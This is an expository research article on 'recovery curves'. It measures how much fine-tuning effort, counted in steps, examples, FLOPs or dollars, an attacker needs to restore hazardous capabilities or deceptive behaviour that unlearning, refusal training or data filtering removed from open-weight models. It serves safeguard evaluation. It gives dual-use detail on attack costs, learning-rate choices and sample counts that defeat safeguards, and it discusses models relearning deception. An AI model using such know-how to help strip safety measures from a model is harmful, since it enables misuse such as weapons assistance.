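# Recovery curves: measuring how much attacker effort a model safeguard withstands

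## Why one score after an attack is not enough

A recovery curve is a graph of how much of a harmful capability an attacker restores to an AI model as the attacker spends more effort retraining it. Researchers use these curves to test safeguards that developers apply before release, meant to remove or suppress a capability such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen such safeguards and reports that researchers typically test them against an attack with a fixed training budget, which yields one score at one level of effort.

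### Open weights and the safeguards inside them

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts while training it on text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and train it further. A developer that keeps the weights private can monitor what users type, filter the model's output and withdraw access, but none of these controls work once the weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can roll back the copies people have already downloaded.

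Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Organisations routinely do it to fit a model to their own documents. A fine-tuning attack uses the same tools to restore a harmful capability. The attacker may update every weight (full fine-tuning) or only a small set of added weights (low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA). In both cases, the attacker starts from a model that someone else has already paid to train.

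A safeguard here is a change the developer makes before release so that the model does not provide the harmful capability. Developers have tried three broad kinds.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, typically with examples of such requests paired with refusals. This changes the model's answers but may leave the underlying knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a capability, so a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task restores the capability.

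Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a trained model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a model that shows none of the knowledge in a chosen "forget" corpus and performs as before on everything unrelated. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called CUT. One term of its training objective pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice, while a second term keeps its activations on harmless text where they were.

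Data filtering acts even earlier, with the developer removing material on the topic before training the model. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents using a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier also reviewed some of the flagged documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. An attacker has to teach such a model the subject, whereas after refusal training or unlearning the attacker may only need to uncover knowledge the model still has.

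### What the scores stand for

A public test of whether a model can help build a weapon would itself help people build weapons, so researchers use proxies. The usual proxy for biology is WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions that Li and colleagues released as part of a larger benchmark. Guessing scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, leaving out the most sensitive material. The team also withheld 122 biology questions it judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is fair evidence that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more dangerous facts.

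The score is much weaker evidence of danger. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help, but they warn that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model would offer the information in a helpful form to someone planning an attack, and a model that has memorised a sentence from an open-access paper gets the same mark as one that understands it. Real assistance may also require skills the questions do not test, such as interpreting images or using software tools.

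If a model's score on WMDP-Bio rises from 25% to the mid-40s during an attack, the increase may reflect little knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46%. They therefore scored their models on a subset of 868 questions, which excludes those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and on a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. One type of attack, which perturbs a model's internal activations, worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but failed in the second version. The team suspects that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

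For refusal training, the natural measure is instead whether the model complies with harmful requests. Evaluators often use StrongREJECT, in which a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the request.

A second set of tests checks that the model still works. The most common is MMLU, a question set covering 57 subjects from law to physics. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU without the four subjects closest to their filter's topic, along with tests of everyday reasoning (PIQA and HellaSwag) and text comprehension (LAMBADA). An average score can hide damage in a single subject. When Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, its WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is below chance.

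### The curve, and why it has two lines

Let x be the effort an attacker has spent, and let h(x) and g(x) be the model's harmful and general capabilities after that effort. The recovery curve is the plot of h(x) against x, with g(x) alongside. At x = 0, h and g describe the model as released. An evaluator draws the curve by running an attack, saving copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way, and scoring each checkpoint for harmful and general capability. A conventional post-attack result is a single point on this plot.

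Zloczower and colleagues drew plots of this kind for safeguards against harmful fine-tuning and called them "cost curves". Each curve has 21 checkpoints, spaced roughly logarithmically between step 1 and step 3,375, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. They also ran the same attack on the model without the safeguard. Without that comparison, a flat h(x) would be hard to interpret, because a weak attack and a strong safeguard both produce one. The team notes a drawback of taking all the checkpoints from one long run. The early ones fall in a warm-up phase with a small learning rate, so they do not show how little training an attacker who planned a short run would need.

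The line for g(x) is there because a model that has lost its general capability is of little use to an attacker. Fine-tuning hard on harmful text can leave a model that complies with requests but can't give useful answers, and some safeguards are designed to cause this collapse. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a variant of MMLU, falls by no more than 10% relative to its starting value. Without this limit, attacks produced models that the StrongREJECT judge rated as harmful but that may have lacked the ability to give practical help. The paper concedes that a successful attack may not always need to preserve general capability, and it defends the limit mainly as a guard against attacks that overfit to the safety score. That seems right, but evaluators then have to choose the limit, and relaxing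 it to 20% raised the harmfulness that attacks could reach, most noticeably for two of the smaller models.

Their main result covers 21 models and nine attacks, with 40 trial settings for each pairing. The highest StrongREJECT score after an attack exceeded 0.74 for every model, which is strong evidence that none of these models is safe from tampering. A single score is much less useful to a developer choosing between two safeguards that both eventually fail, since one might fail after a few dozen steps and the other after several thousand.

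A single score is not enough because the developer commits to a safeguard before release, and the attacker decides afterward how long to train. The attacker can inspect the weights, choose the data and method, and continue until satisfied or out of money. A test that ends at step 500 only measures how the safeguard holds up against attackers who stop there. Zloczower and colleagues follow earlier advice on adversarial attacks from Carlini and colleagues, who recommended plotting an attack's success against its number of iterations because few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. In Zloczower and colleagues' runs, every defended model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at the start.

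### An early proposal to raise the cost

The idea that a safeguard should make misuse expensive, without having to make it impossible, goes back at least to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They argued that developers should assume that attackers will get hold of a model's parameters sooner or later, and pointed to Meta's Llama, which leaked online although Meta had restricted access to it. A good safeguard, on their account, raises the cost of adapting the model to a harmful task until the attacker "would rather start from scratch". They gave this two precise forms:

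- Data advantage at n examples = the best harmful-task score an attacker gets by fine-tuning the released model on n examples, minus the best score from a randomly initialised model with the same n examples.
- Compute saving at performance p = the computation needed to reach p from a randomly initialised model, minus the computation needed to reach p from the released one.

A perfect safeguard reduces both the data advantage and the compute saving to zero or below. On a recovery curve, the data advantage compares capability at a given level of effort, and the compute saving compares the effort needed to reach a given level of capability.

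Henderson and colleagues measured only the data advantage and left compute to future work. They tested BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on a collection of professional biographies. The model had to remain able to identify a person's profession while being hard to train to identify the person's gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even an untrained model learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. Their training method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning in an inner loop and uses an outer loop to adjust the model so that the simulated attacker does badly.

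They then simulated attacks with datasets of several sizes, using 50 trial settings each time and six repetitions. At every size, the protected model was about as hard to adapt to the gender task as a randomly initialised one. An older method that only removes the information from the model's internal representations had no visible effect. The attacker could tune its settings on the full evaluation data, which makes the result more convincing because it favours the attacker. But a two-way labelling task in a tiny model is very different from weapons knowledge in a large one. The attacker could also train for up to 1,000 steps, so the results measure effort in examples but not in computation.

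Work on unlearning led to a similar idea. Barez and colleagues note that early research on image models tended to measure how long it took, or how hard it was, to relearn what a model had lost. They also list several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning restored supposedly unlearned knowledge to language models. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in CUT. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text until its loss levelled off, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. There is little doubt, then, that an attacker can recover an unlearned capability, but how much effort it takes is still an open question.

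### Two invented safeguards

The final score can be a poor guide to how much effort an attack took, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer tries two safeguards, A and B, on the same model and runs the same fine-tuning attack against each. Harmful capability h is accuracy on a four-choice test, so chance is 0.25. General capability g stays level throughout.

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
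|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h under safeguard A (invented) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| h under safeguard B (invented) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An attacker who runs 300 steps gets nothing from the model with safeguard A, while the model with safeguard B reaches 0.45 by step 100. Someone who looks only at the last column, where A has 0.65 and B has 0.45, would miss this and pick B. The order reverses somewhere between steps 300 and 400, but A's jump can't be located more exactly from the table because nobody scored the model in between. It is also unclear how bad B's 0.45 is, because if the test were the full WMDP-Bio, a model could reach that score by choosing the longest answer.

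So neither safeguard is better outright, and an evaluator who wants to choose between them has to make three decisions. The first is the unit of effort. A hundred steps on a large model take far more computation than a hundred on a small one, and an attacker short of suitable text will care more about the number of examples than about steps or computation. The second is the threshold at which the capability counts as restored. At a threshold of 0.40, B fails within 100 steps and A holds for at least 300, but at 0.60, A fails by step 400 and B holds for the whole test. The third is how to summarise each curve, for example by the point where it crosses the threshold or by the area beneath it. Different summaries can rank the safeguards differently.

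The result also depends on which attacks were tried. Each row of the table comes from one attack, and a better one might defeat A in 50 steps, so the measured number of steps is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that state-of-the-art defences resist several hundred. How much a safeguard helps also depends on the budget, which is the most effort that a specified kind of attacker could plausibly make. A's resistance for 300 steps is an obstacle to an attacker who can run only 200, but a short delay for one who can run 10,000.

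## Units of attacker effort: examples, steps, compute and money

Steps were a fair unit for comparing the two invented safeguards because both protected the same model and faced the same attack. Between studies, differences in model size and in the amount of text per step can change the computation required for 1,000 steps several hundredfold, so steps are a poor unit for comparing their results.

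### From examples to floating-point operations

An example is one item of training data, such as a question with its answer or a passage from a scientific paper. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each step uses a batch of one or more examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. If every example fills the same length, then

tokens = steps × batch size × sequence length.

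This counts every token the model trains on, including repeats in later epochs. If short examples leave part of the sequence empty, the formula gives an upper limit on the number of tokens.

Computation is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications that make up training. A standard approximation is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original weights frozen, which avoids up to a third of the operations. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the parameter count in the formula should include only those.

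The formula also leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by adding 12 × layers × context length × width for every token. The correction is usually small. It adds roughly 8% for a language model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 2,048 tokens, which is typical for a model with about 7 billion parameters.

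The number of tokens in a training step varies widely between attacks. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or about 30,500 tokens a step. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that read amino-acid sequences, then retrained those models on the missing proteins with 262,144 tokens a step. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, attacked models of 32 billion parameters with one example per step, and the answers in their training data were about 500 tokens long. The table applies the simple formula to 1,000 steps of each attack.

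| Attack | Parameters | Tokens in 1,000 steps | FLOPs in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 30.5 million | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, smallest model | 8 million | 262 million | 1.3 × 10^16 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | 3 billion | 262 million | 4.7 × 10^18 |
| Tang and Khanna | 32 billion | about 0.5 million | about 10^17 |

The two protein models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the larger one needed 375 times as much computation. Tang and Khanna's models are the largest in the table but rank third in computation because each step used so little text. A safeguard reported to withstand 1,000 steps could therefore be withstanding almost any amount of effort.

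### What the longest Deep Ignorance attack cost

To turn FLOPs into money, an evaluator needs the speed of a chip and the price of renting it:

dollars = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) ÷ 3,600 × hourly price.

Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the chip, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, Maiwald and colleagues assume a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, a utilisation of 34% and a price of $4 an hour. They call the 34% conservative because Meta reported 38–43% for training its Llama 3 models.

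With those figures, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* works out as follows:

- Computation: 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs.
- Time: 1.3 × 10^19 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.34) ≈ 37,600 seconds, or 10.4 H100-hours.
- Price: 10.4 hours × $4 ≈ $42.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate about $50 using a different method. They start with four fine-tuning runs that took O'Brien and colleagues roughly 17 hours on two H200 chips. That is 34 chip-hours, or 8.5 per run, which they round up to about 10 for a run that updates every weight. They assume a price of $5 per chip-hour. The two estimates agree on chip-hours, as expected, because the H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. Most of the difference between $42 and $50 comes from the assumed rental price.

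A figure of about $200 for the same attack also circulates, usually without the calculation behind it. It could come from counting all four runs, which cost $170 at $5 an hour, or from assuming a badly tuned set-up that takes 50 hours at $4 an hour. A run that slow would use only 7% of the chip's peak speed. Both are reasonable estimates of what a real attacker might spend. The $50 estimate is better supported as the price of one competent run because it uses measured hours.

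An individual could afford the attack at either $42 or $200, but the difference matters when comparing safeguards. If one team priced its attack the first way and another the second, two equally strong safeguards would appear to differ almost fivefold. Publishing the FLOPs, utilisation and hourly price alongside the dollar figure avoids this problem.

All three figures are the cost of a whole attack of fixed length. They equal the recovery cost only if the capability came back at the last step. The recovery cost is lower if it came back earlier and higher if it had not come back by then.

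### Repeating examples and finding new ones

An attacker who trains a model on 100 examples for 30 epochs shows it 3,000 examples, counting repeats. Another attacker who trains once on 3,000 different examples, with the same example length and batch size, takes the same number of steps, uses the same FLOPs and pays the same amount for compute. A curve drawn against compute puts both attackers at the same point on the horizontal axis, even though the second had to find thirty times as many examples and the model learned from much more information.

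Tang and Khanna measured attacker effort in examples and call the resulting curve a relearning ladder. They removed a form of deception in which a model instructed to please the user endorses a false claim that it rejects when asked neutrally. To do this, they trained two models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, to answer honestly under the same pressure. For a hardened version, they also simulated 16 steps of an attack during this training and taught the model to stay honest afterwards.

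The attacker then fine-tunes the model on pairs of pressured questions and deceptive answers. The table gives the share of held-out questions on which at least one of three sampled answers asserted the false claim after an attack with pairs from the unlearning data. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | No safeguard | 0 pairs | 10 pairs | 25 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, plain unlearning | 71.1% | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% | 72.5% |
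| QwQ, hardened | 71.1% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 85.7% | – |
| R1, plain unlearning | 63.1% | 4.9% | 82.5% | 56.3% | – |
| R1, hardened | 63.1% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.3% | 67.0% |

Hardened QwQ withstands ten pairs but has fully reverted by twenty-five. Hardened R1 gives way somewhere between twenty-five and fifty. A test that stopped at ten pairs would have made both models look robust. The scores for plain unlearning on R1 drop as the number of pairs increases from ten to twenty-five, so a recovery curve need not rise steadily.

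Money would be a useless unit here because the whole ladder would appear at zero on an axis marked in dollars. Twenty-five answers of 500 tokens take about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOPs on a model with 32 billion parameters. At the speed assumed above, that takes seven seconds on an H100 and costs less than one cent.

The choice of examples also changes the result. Hardened QwQ reached 85.7% with twenty-five pairs from the unlearning data, but 67.4% with twenty-five pairs from questions that the unlearning had not covered. It reached 34.4% when the attack reused the unlearning questions but sampled new deceptive answers. Another comparison used ten pairs on a version of QwQ without the hardening, and the test mainly measured flattery of the user. When only three of the pairs dealt with flattery, the model stayed at 2.6% in one run. When all ten did, it reached 79.9%. So a sample count describes effort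 only if the source and content of the samples are also given.

Every training step in the ladder uses one new pair, so examples and steps rise together. The scores therefore can't show whether hardened QwQ's safeguard failed because the model had seen twenty-five different pairs or because it had taken twenty-five steps. The difference matters to an attacker with only ten pairs, who could train on them two or three times with almost no extra compute.

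Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) use separate graphs for the number of epochs and the number of samples in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They unlearned biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B with a standard method, NPO, and compared NPO alone with NPO plus their own safeguard, BECON, which is meant to make each step of harmful training less effective. The attacker fine-tunes on text from the set that the model had unlearned. Their score is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio, so subtracting it from one gives the accuracy used so far.

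| | Accuracy after 3 epochs | Accuracy with 60 samples |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 51% | 63% |
| NPO with BECON | 26% | 36% |

Plain NPO started at 26%, about the level of guessing. Three epochs of relearning left the BECON model at about that level, while sixty samples raised it by about ten points. Extra samples may therefore threaten this safeguard more than extra epochs, though two measurements are weak evidence. The effects of epochs and samples also depend on each other. Three epochs over 20 samples present 60 examples to the model, counting repeats, and three epochs over 60 samples present 180. Nguyen and colleagues used four examples per update, so these would be 15 and 45 steps. To separate the effects fully, an evaluator would test several numbers of epochs at each of several sample counts.

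An attack with sixty samples is also small. Even at 2,000 tokens each, the samples would total 120,000 tokens, about 1/2,500 of the text in the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues. The result is evidence about attackers with very little data, not about the many who could collect several thousand passages.

### Costs that no training meter records

Every figure so far counts effort only from the start of training, after the attacker has prepared the data and chosen the settings. For many attackers, much of the effort comes before that.

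Finding or writing the data may be the largest part of the attacker's effort. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million tokens of papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk. The compute bill of about $42 excludes the experts' time. Suppose a paper runs to roughly 10,000 tokens and an expert needs one minute to judge it. Labelling would then take about 500 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost about $25,000, or 600 times as much as the training run. If someone has already published a suitable collection, the data costs nothing. Maiwald and colleagues leave data costs out of their estimates because most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but they warn that this may not hold for other kinds of data.

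Measured effort also leaves out the search for good settings. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, doesn't affect the number of examples, steps or FLOPs. But when Tang and Khanna tripled it, the attack became far more effective with the same ten pairs, leaving hardened QwQ at 72.9% instead of 4.0% and hardened R1 at 49.5% instead of 10.7%.

A separate experiment by Nguyen and colleagues helps quantify this. They trained Llama-2-7B with BECON on harmful instructions and recorded the percentage of its answers to malicious questions that a moderation model flagged. After five epochs at a learning rate of 10^-5, the figure was 1.0%. Training for fifty epochs at the same rate raised it to 50.2%, while training for five epochs at ten times the rate raised it to 47.9%. A compute curve drawn only at the lower rate would therefore overstate the compute needed for that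 much recovery about tenfold. Trying all six of the learning rates in their test, at five epochs each, would take thirty epochs in total, still fewer than the fifty-epoch run.

For larger attacks, the search for training settings can account for most of the cost. Trying 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, would cost about $1,700 at $42 a run, though an attacker could save money by testing settings on short runs first. Whether to count the search depends on who is attacking. The first person to break a safeguard pays for the search, while someone who copies published settings pays for one run, and someone who downloads the retrained model pays for none.

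The total should also include failed runs. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated a 20-epoch attack on an older safeguard, RepNoise, with three random seeds, the flagged share was 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9%. If part of that spread comes from chance in the attack, an attacker who does badly the first time gains by trying again, and the expected effort is that of two or three runs. An evaluator who uses only one seed could overestimate or underestimate the safeguard.

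Skill is harder to price. Maiwald and colleagues note that some actors may lack the ability to fine-tune a language model, and they could not carry out even a $50 attack without help. Free software and AI coding assistants have lowered this barrier, and a developer cannot control how fast it falls. An attacker must also be able to tell whether the attack has worked. Evaluators can check answers against a key, but someone seeking help with a weapon may not recognise a confident wrong answer, and testing it by experiment would cost far more than the fine-tuning.

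Leaving out the cost of data, search and skill makes an attack look cheaper than it would be for a newcomer, while poorly chosen settings make it look more expensive than it would be for an expert. A dollar figure from a single run is therefore a fair estimate for someone who already has the data and a working recipe, but a weak guide to anyone else's costs.

### Choosing the unit

Steps are adequate for comparing a safeguarded model with its undefended counterpart if both undergo the same attack with the same batch size and sequence length. Tokens are better if the batch size or sequence length varies but the model stays the same. Comparing models of different sizes requires FLOPs. Henderson and colleagues asked whether an attacker would save anything over training from scratch, and FLOPs also suit this question because they measure both options on the same scale, whatever hardware the attacker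 has.

Accelerator-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, measure what a particular team used, including the time its chips spent idle. They are the natural unit for an attacker who has a few chips for a limited time, or who already owns them and pays no rent. The measurement should name the chip, since an older chip does less work in an hour. Dollar figures allow comparison with an attacker's budget. They should include the hourly price and its date, because the cost of computation falls over time.

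The number of distinct examples matters most when suitable text is scarce, or when a safeguard fails so quickly that the attack uses almost no compute, as on the relearning ladder. This is often the case after refusal training or unlearning. After data filtering, an attacker may need a lot of text and a lot of compute to train on it.

A study need not choose one unit if it reports the parameter count, the number of distinct examples, their average length, the batch size and the number of epochs. Readers can use these to calculate steps, tokens and FLOPs, and then estimate the cost at current prices. Hours, however, have to be measured during the run, because hardware utilisation varies between set-ups.

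## When a capability counts as recovered

After choosing a unit of effort for the horizontal axis, an evaluator has to decide what score counts as recovering the capability. Even after the evaluator sets that threshold, noise in the scores can shift the measured recovery point by hundreds of steps.

### Recovery cost and the floor on general capability

Let τ be the recovery threshold, the level of harmful capability that counts as restored. Let γ be the floor, the lowest general capability at which the model is still useful to the attacker. For a given attack,

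recovery cost = the smallest x at which h(x) ≥ τ and g(x) ≥ γ.

Both conditions must hold at the same checkpoint. A later collapse in g doesn't matter, because the attacker can keep the checkpoint that worked. If no checkpoint meets both conditions, the attack has not recovered the capability, however high h went. Raising τ or γ can increase the recovery cost but never reduce it.

Without a floor on capability, a search for the most harmful model can end with a broken one. Hossain and colleagues selected the full fine-tuning attack that gave Qwen3-8B its highest StrongREJECT score, without limiting the loss of capability. That attack reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Their usual limit, a relative drop of 10%, would have put the floor at about 53%. In their experiments, when MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and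 coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. So a model below the floor has probably suffered real damage. The figures are weaker evidence of whether a model above the floor has kept all its other abilities.

The evaluator also has to choose the score from which to measure the drop. Hossain and colleagues use the released model's score, with the safeguard in place. One safeguard they tested, TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks. It left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. A 10% drop from the TAR model's score puts the floor at 0.16. A 10% drop from the undefended model's score would put it at about 0.41, and the TAR model would be below that before any attack.

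A floor based on the released model tests how much damage the attack did, while one based on the undefended model tests whether the attacker ends up with a useful model. But with a floor based on the undefended model, a developer can also score well by releasing a ruined model. Evaluators should report g(0) for both models, whichever floor they use.

### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed score. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 60% on WMDP-Bio. A fixed score represents the same measured capability for every safeguard, but it may not suit every model. If a small model scores only 55% without any safeguard, an attack could undo the safeguard completely and still miss the threshold. A fixed score can also be too low. On the full WMDP-Bio, a model that had only learned to pick the longest answer would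 count as recovered at any threshold below 46%.

Another option is to count a capability as recovered when the model matches its undefended counterpart. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, call a filtered protein model recovered when it performs as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. This criterion adjusts for the model's size and quality, but the evaluator has to decide when to score the counterpart. After unlearning, the counterpart's score at release is a sensible reference because that model still has the knowledge. That score is a poor reference for a safeguard meant to protect refusals, because an ordinary chat model also refuses most harmful requests at release, so the two models could match before anyone had attacked either. In that case, the reference should be the counterpart's score after the same attack.

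Requiring exact parity could also delay the measured recovery by thousands of steps over a gap too small to matter, because curves often flatten as they approach the counterpart's level. Evaluators can avoid this by allowing a margin, such as 0.02, that they set before seeing the results.

The threshold can also be a share of the lost capability. If h_ref is the counterpart's score, then

share regained = (h(x) − h(0)) ÷ (h_ref − h(0)).

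The recovered share is 0 at release and 1 at parity. For example, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues cut a model's WMDP-Bio accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3%. An attack that raised it to 47.4% would have recovered half of the lost accuracy.

The share of the loss regained is useful for comparing models that had different scores before unlearning, which is why *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses relative measures. It is unreliable when the safeguard removed little capability. If h_ref is 0.65 and h(0) is 0.60, a measurement error of 0.05 looks like complete recovery. The same share can also correspond to different levels of capability. With h_ref at 0.65, regaining 80% of the loss means reaching 0.57 if h(0) is 0.25, but 0.61 if h(0) is 0.45.

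Published "recovery rates" use several formulas. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. They gave the unlearned and original models the same retraining, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. The result was above 88% for knowledge from the models' original training. Their formula does not subtract the starting score. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divides the accuracy regained under one unlearning method by the accuracy regained under another. It treats any starting accuracy below 25% as 25%, so that a rise from below chance to chance doesn't count as relearning.

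A recovery rate means little without its formula, because different formulas give different rates for the same result. Suppose that unlearning leaves a model at 0.25 accuracy and an attack raises it to 0.57, while the original model scores 0.65 after the same attack. Deeb and Roger's formula divides 0.57 by 0.65, which gives 88%. The share regained is 80%, because the model gained 0.32 of the 0.40 between 0.25 and 0.65. The formula in *Layered Unlearning* divides the model's gain by that of a model unlearned with a rival method, so if the rival went from 0.25 to 0.60, the rate is 91%. Deeb and Roger's formula would also give 38% for a model that was still guessing and scored 0.25.

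The table applies these thresholds to the two invented safeguards from the opening section. With safeguard A, h stayed at 0.25 until step 300 and rose to 0.65 by step 400, while with safeguard B, it rose to 0.45 by step 100 and stayed there until the test ended at step 500. In this example, the undefended model scores 0.65.

| Threshold | Value of τ | Recovery cost of A, in steps | Recovery cost of B, in steps |
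|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 0.40 | 0.40 | 300 to 400 | at most 100 |
| 40% of the loss regained | 0.41 | 300 to 400 | at most 100 |
| 80% of the loss regained | 0.57 | 300 to 400 | more than 500 |
| Fixed score of 0.60 | 0.60 | 300 to 400 | more than 500 |
| Parity | 0.65 | 300 to 400 | more than 500 |

Every threshold above chance and up to 0.45 favours A, and every higher one up to 0.65 favours B. The choice between A and B depends on whether a model that scores 0.45 would already help an attacker, which the curve doesn't show. All five rows use the same checkpoints, so an evaluator can report several thresholds without extra training. Reporting several is better than choosing one after seeing the curves, when an evaluator can easily pick the one that favours a preferred safeguard.

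### Crossings that nobody observes

Evaluators score a model only at checkpoints, so they rarely see exactly when a capability recovers. If h is below τ at step 300 and above it at step 400, recovery took more than 300 and at most 400 steps. Statisticians call this an interval-censored result. A straight line between A's two scores would cross 0.40 at step 338, but there is no evidence that the capability rose steadily. The upper end of the interval is more certain than the lower, because h could have risen above τ and fallen back between two earlier checkpoints.

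The spacing of the checkpoints determines how precisely an evaluator can locate the crossing. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, each checkpoint after the first few comes at about 1.5 times the step number of the one before. The last interval, from step 2,292 to step 3,375, is more than 1,000 steps wide but still locates a crossing to within a factor of 1.5. Twenty-one checkpoints spaced evenly over the same run, starting at step 0, would be about 169 steps apart and could not distinguish a safeguard that failed at step 10 from one that failed at step 150. Logarithmic spacing suits a first test because nobody yet knows whether the safeguard will last for ten steps or thousands. Once the evaluator knows roughly where the crossing lies, a second run can add checkpoints there.

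If h has already reached τ at the first checkpoint after the attack begins, that checkpoint gives only an upper limit on the number of steps needed for recovery. If h does not reach τ during the test, recovery takes more steps than the longest attack tested, by an unknown amount. B's result at τ = 0.60 is therefore "more than 500 steps", not "500 steps" or "never".

When an attack hasn't recovered a capability by the end of a test, recording the test's length as the number of steps needed makes the average too low. For example, if three repeats of an attack recover a capability at 200 steps, at 300 steps and not at all by step 500, entering 500 for the third gives a mean of 333, and leaving it out gives 250. Both means are too low because the third repeat needed more than 500 steps. The median is 300 however long the third would have taken. For larger sets of runs, this kind of data can be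 analyzed with survival analysis methods, which were originally developed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end.

Reporting only the end of a successful attack can overstate the effort it required. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored the biology scores models had lost through unlearning. The published scores come from step 1,000, but 100 steps were enough for complete recovery in most cases. Treating 1,000 steps as the effort required would overstate it at least tenfold in those cases.

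### Noise in the scores

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting difference between the measured score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy on n questions,

standard error = √(h × (1 − h) ÷ n).

With 100 questions and h near one half, the standard error is 0.05. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a measured score of 0.60 is compatible with a true score between about 0.50 and 0.70. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. With the 868 questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, it is about 0.017.

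If the invented test had 100 questions, B's score of 0.45 would be only one standard error above a threshold of 0.40. Five checkpoints in a row at 0.45 would add little evidence, because the evaluator asks the same 100 questions each time and an unusually easy set would raise every score.

The steeper the curve is at the threshold, the less this error changes the measured number of steps to recovery. Where h rises by 0.01 every 100 steps, an error of 0.05 moves the crossing by 500 steps. On a jump as steep as A's, the same error hardly moves it. A threshold in the middle of a steep rise therefore gives a more stable result than one close to a plateau.

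Frequent testing also creates false crossings. If a model is still guessing on a 100-question test and τ is 0.35, it will reach τ about 1.6% of the time. With new questions at each of 21 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false crossing would be about 30%. Using the same questions throughout reduces this risk, but an unusually easy set can then produce false crossings at many checkpoints. A simple remedy is to retest the first checkpoint above τ on held-back questions.

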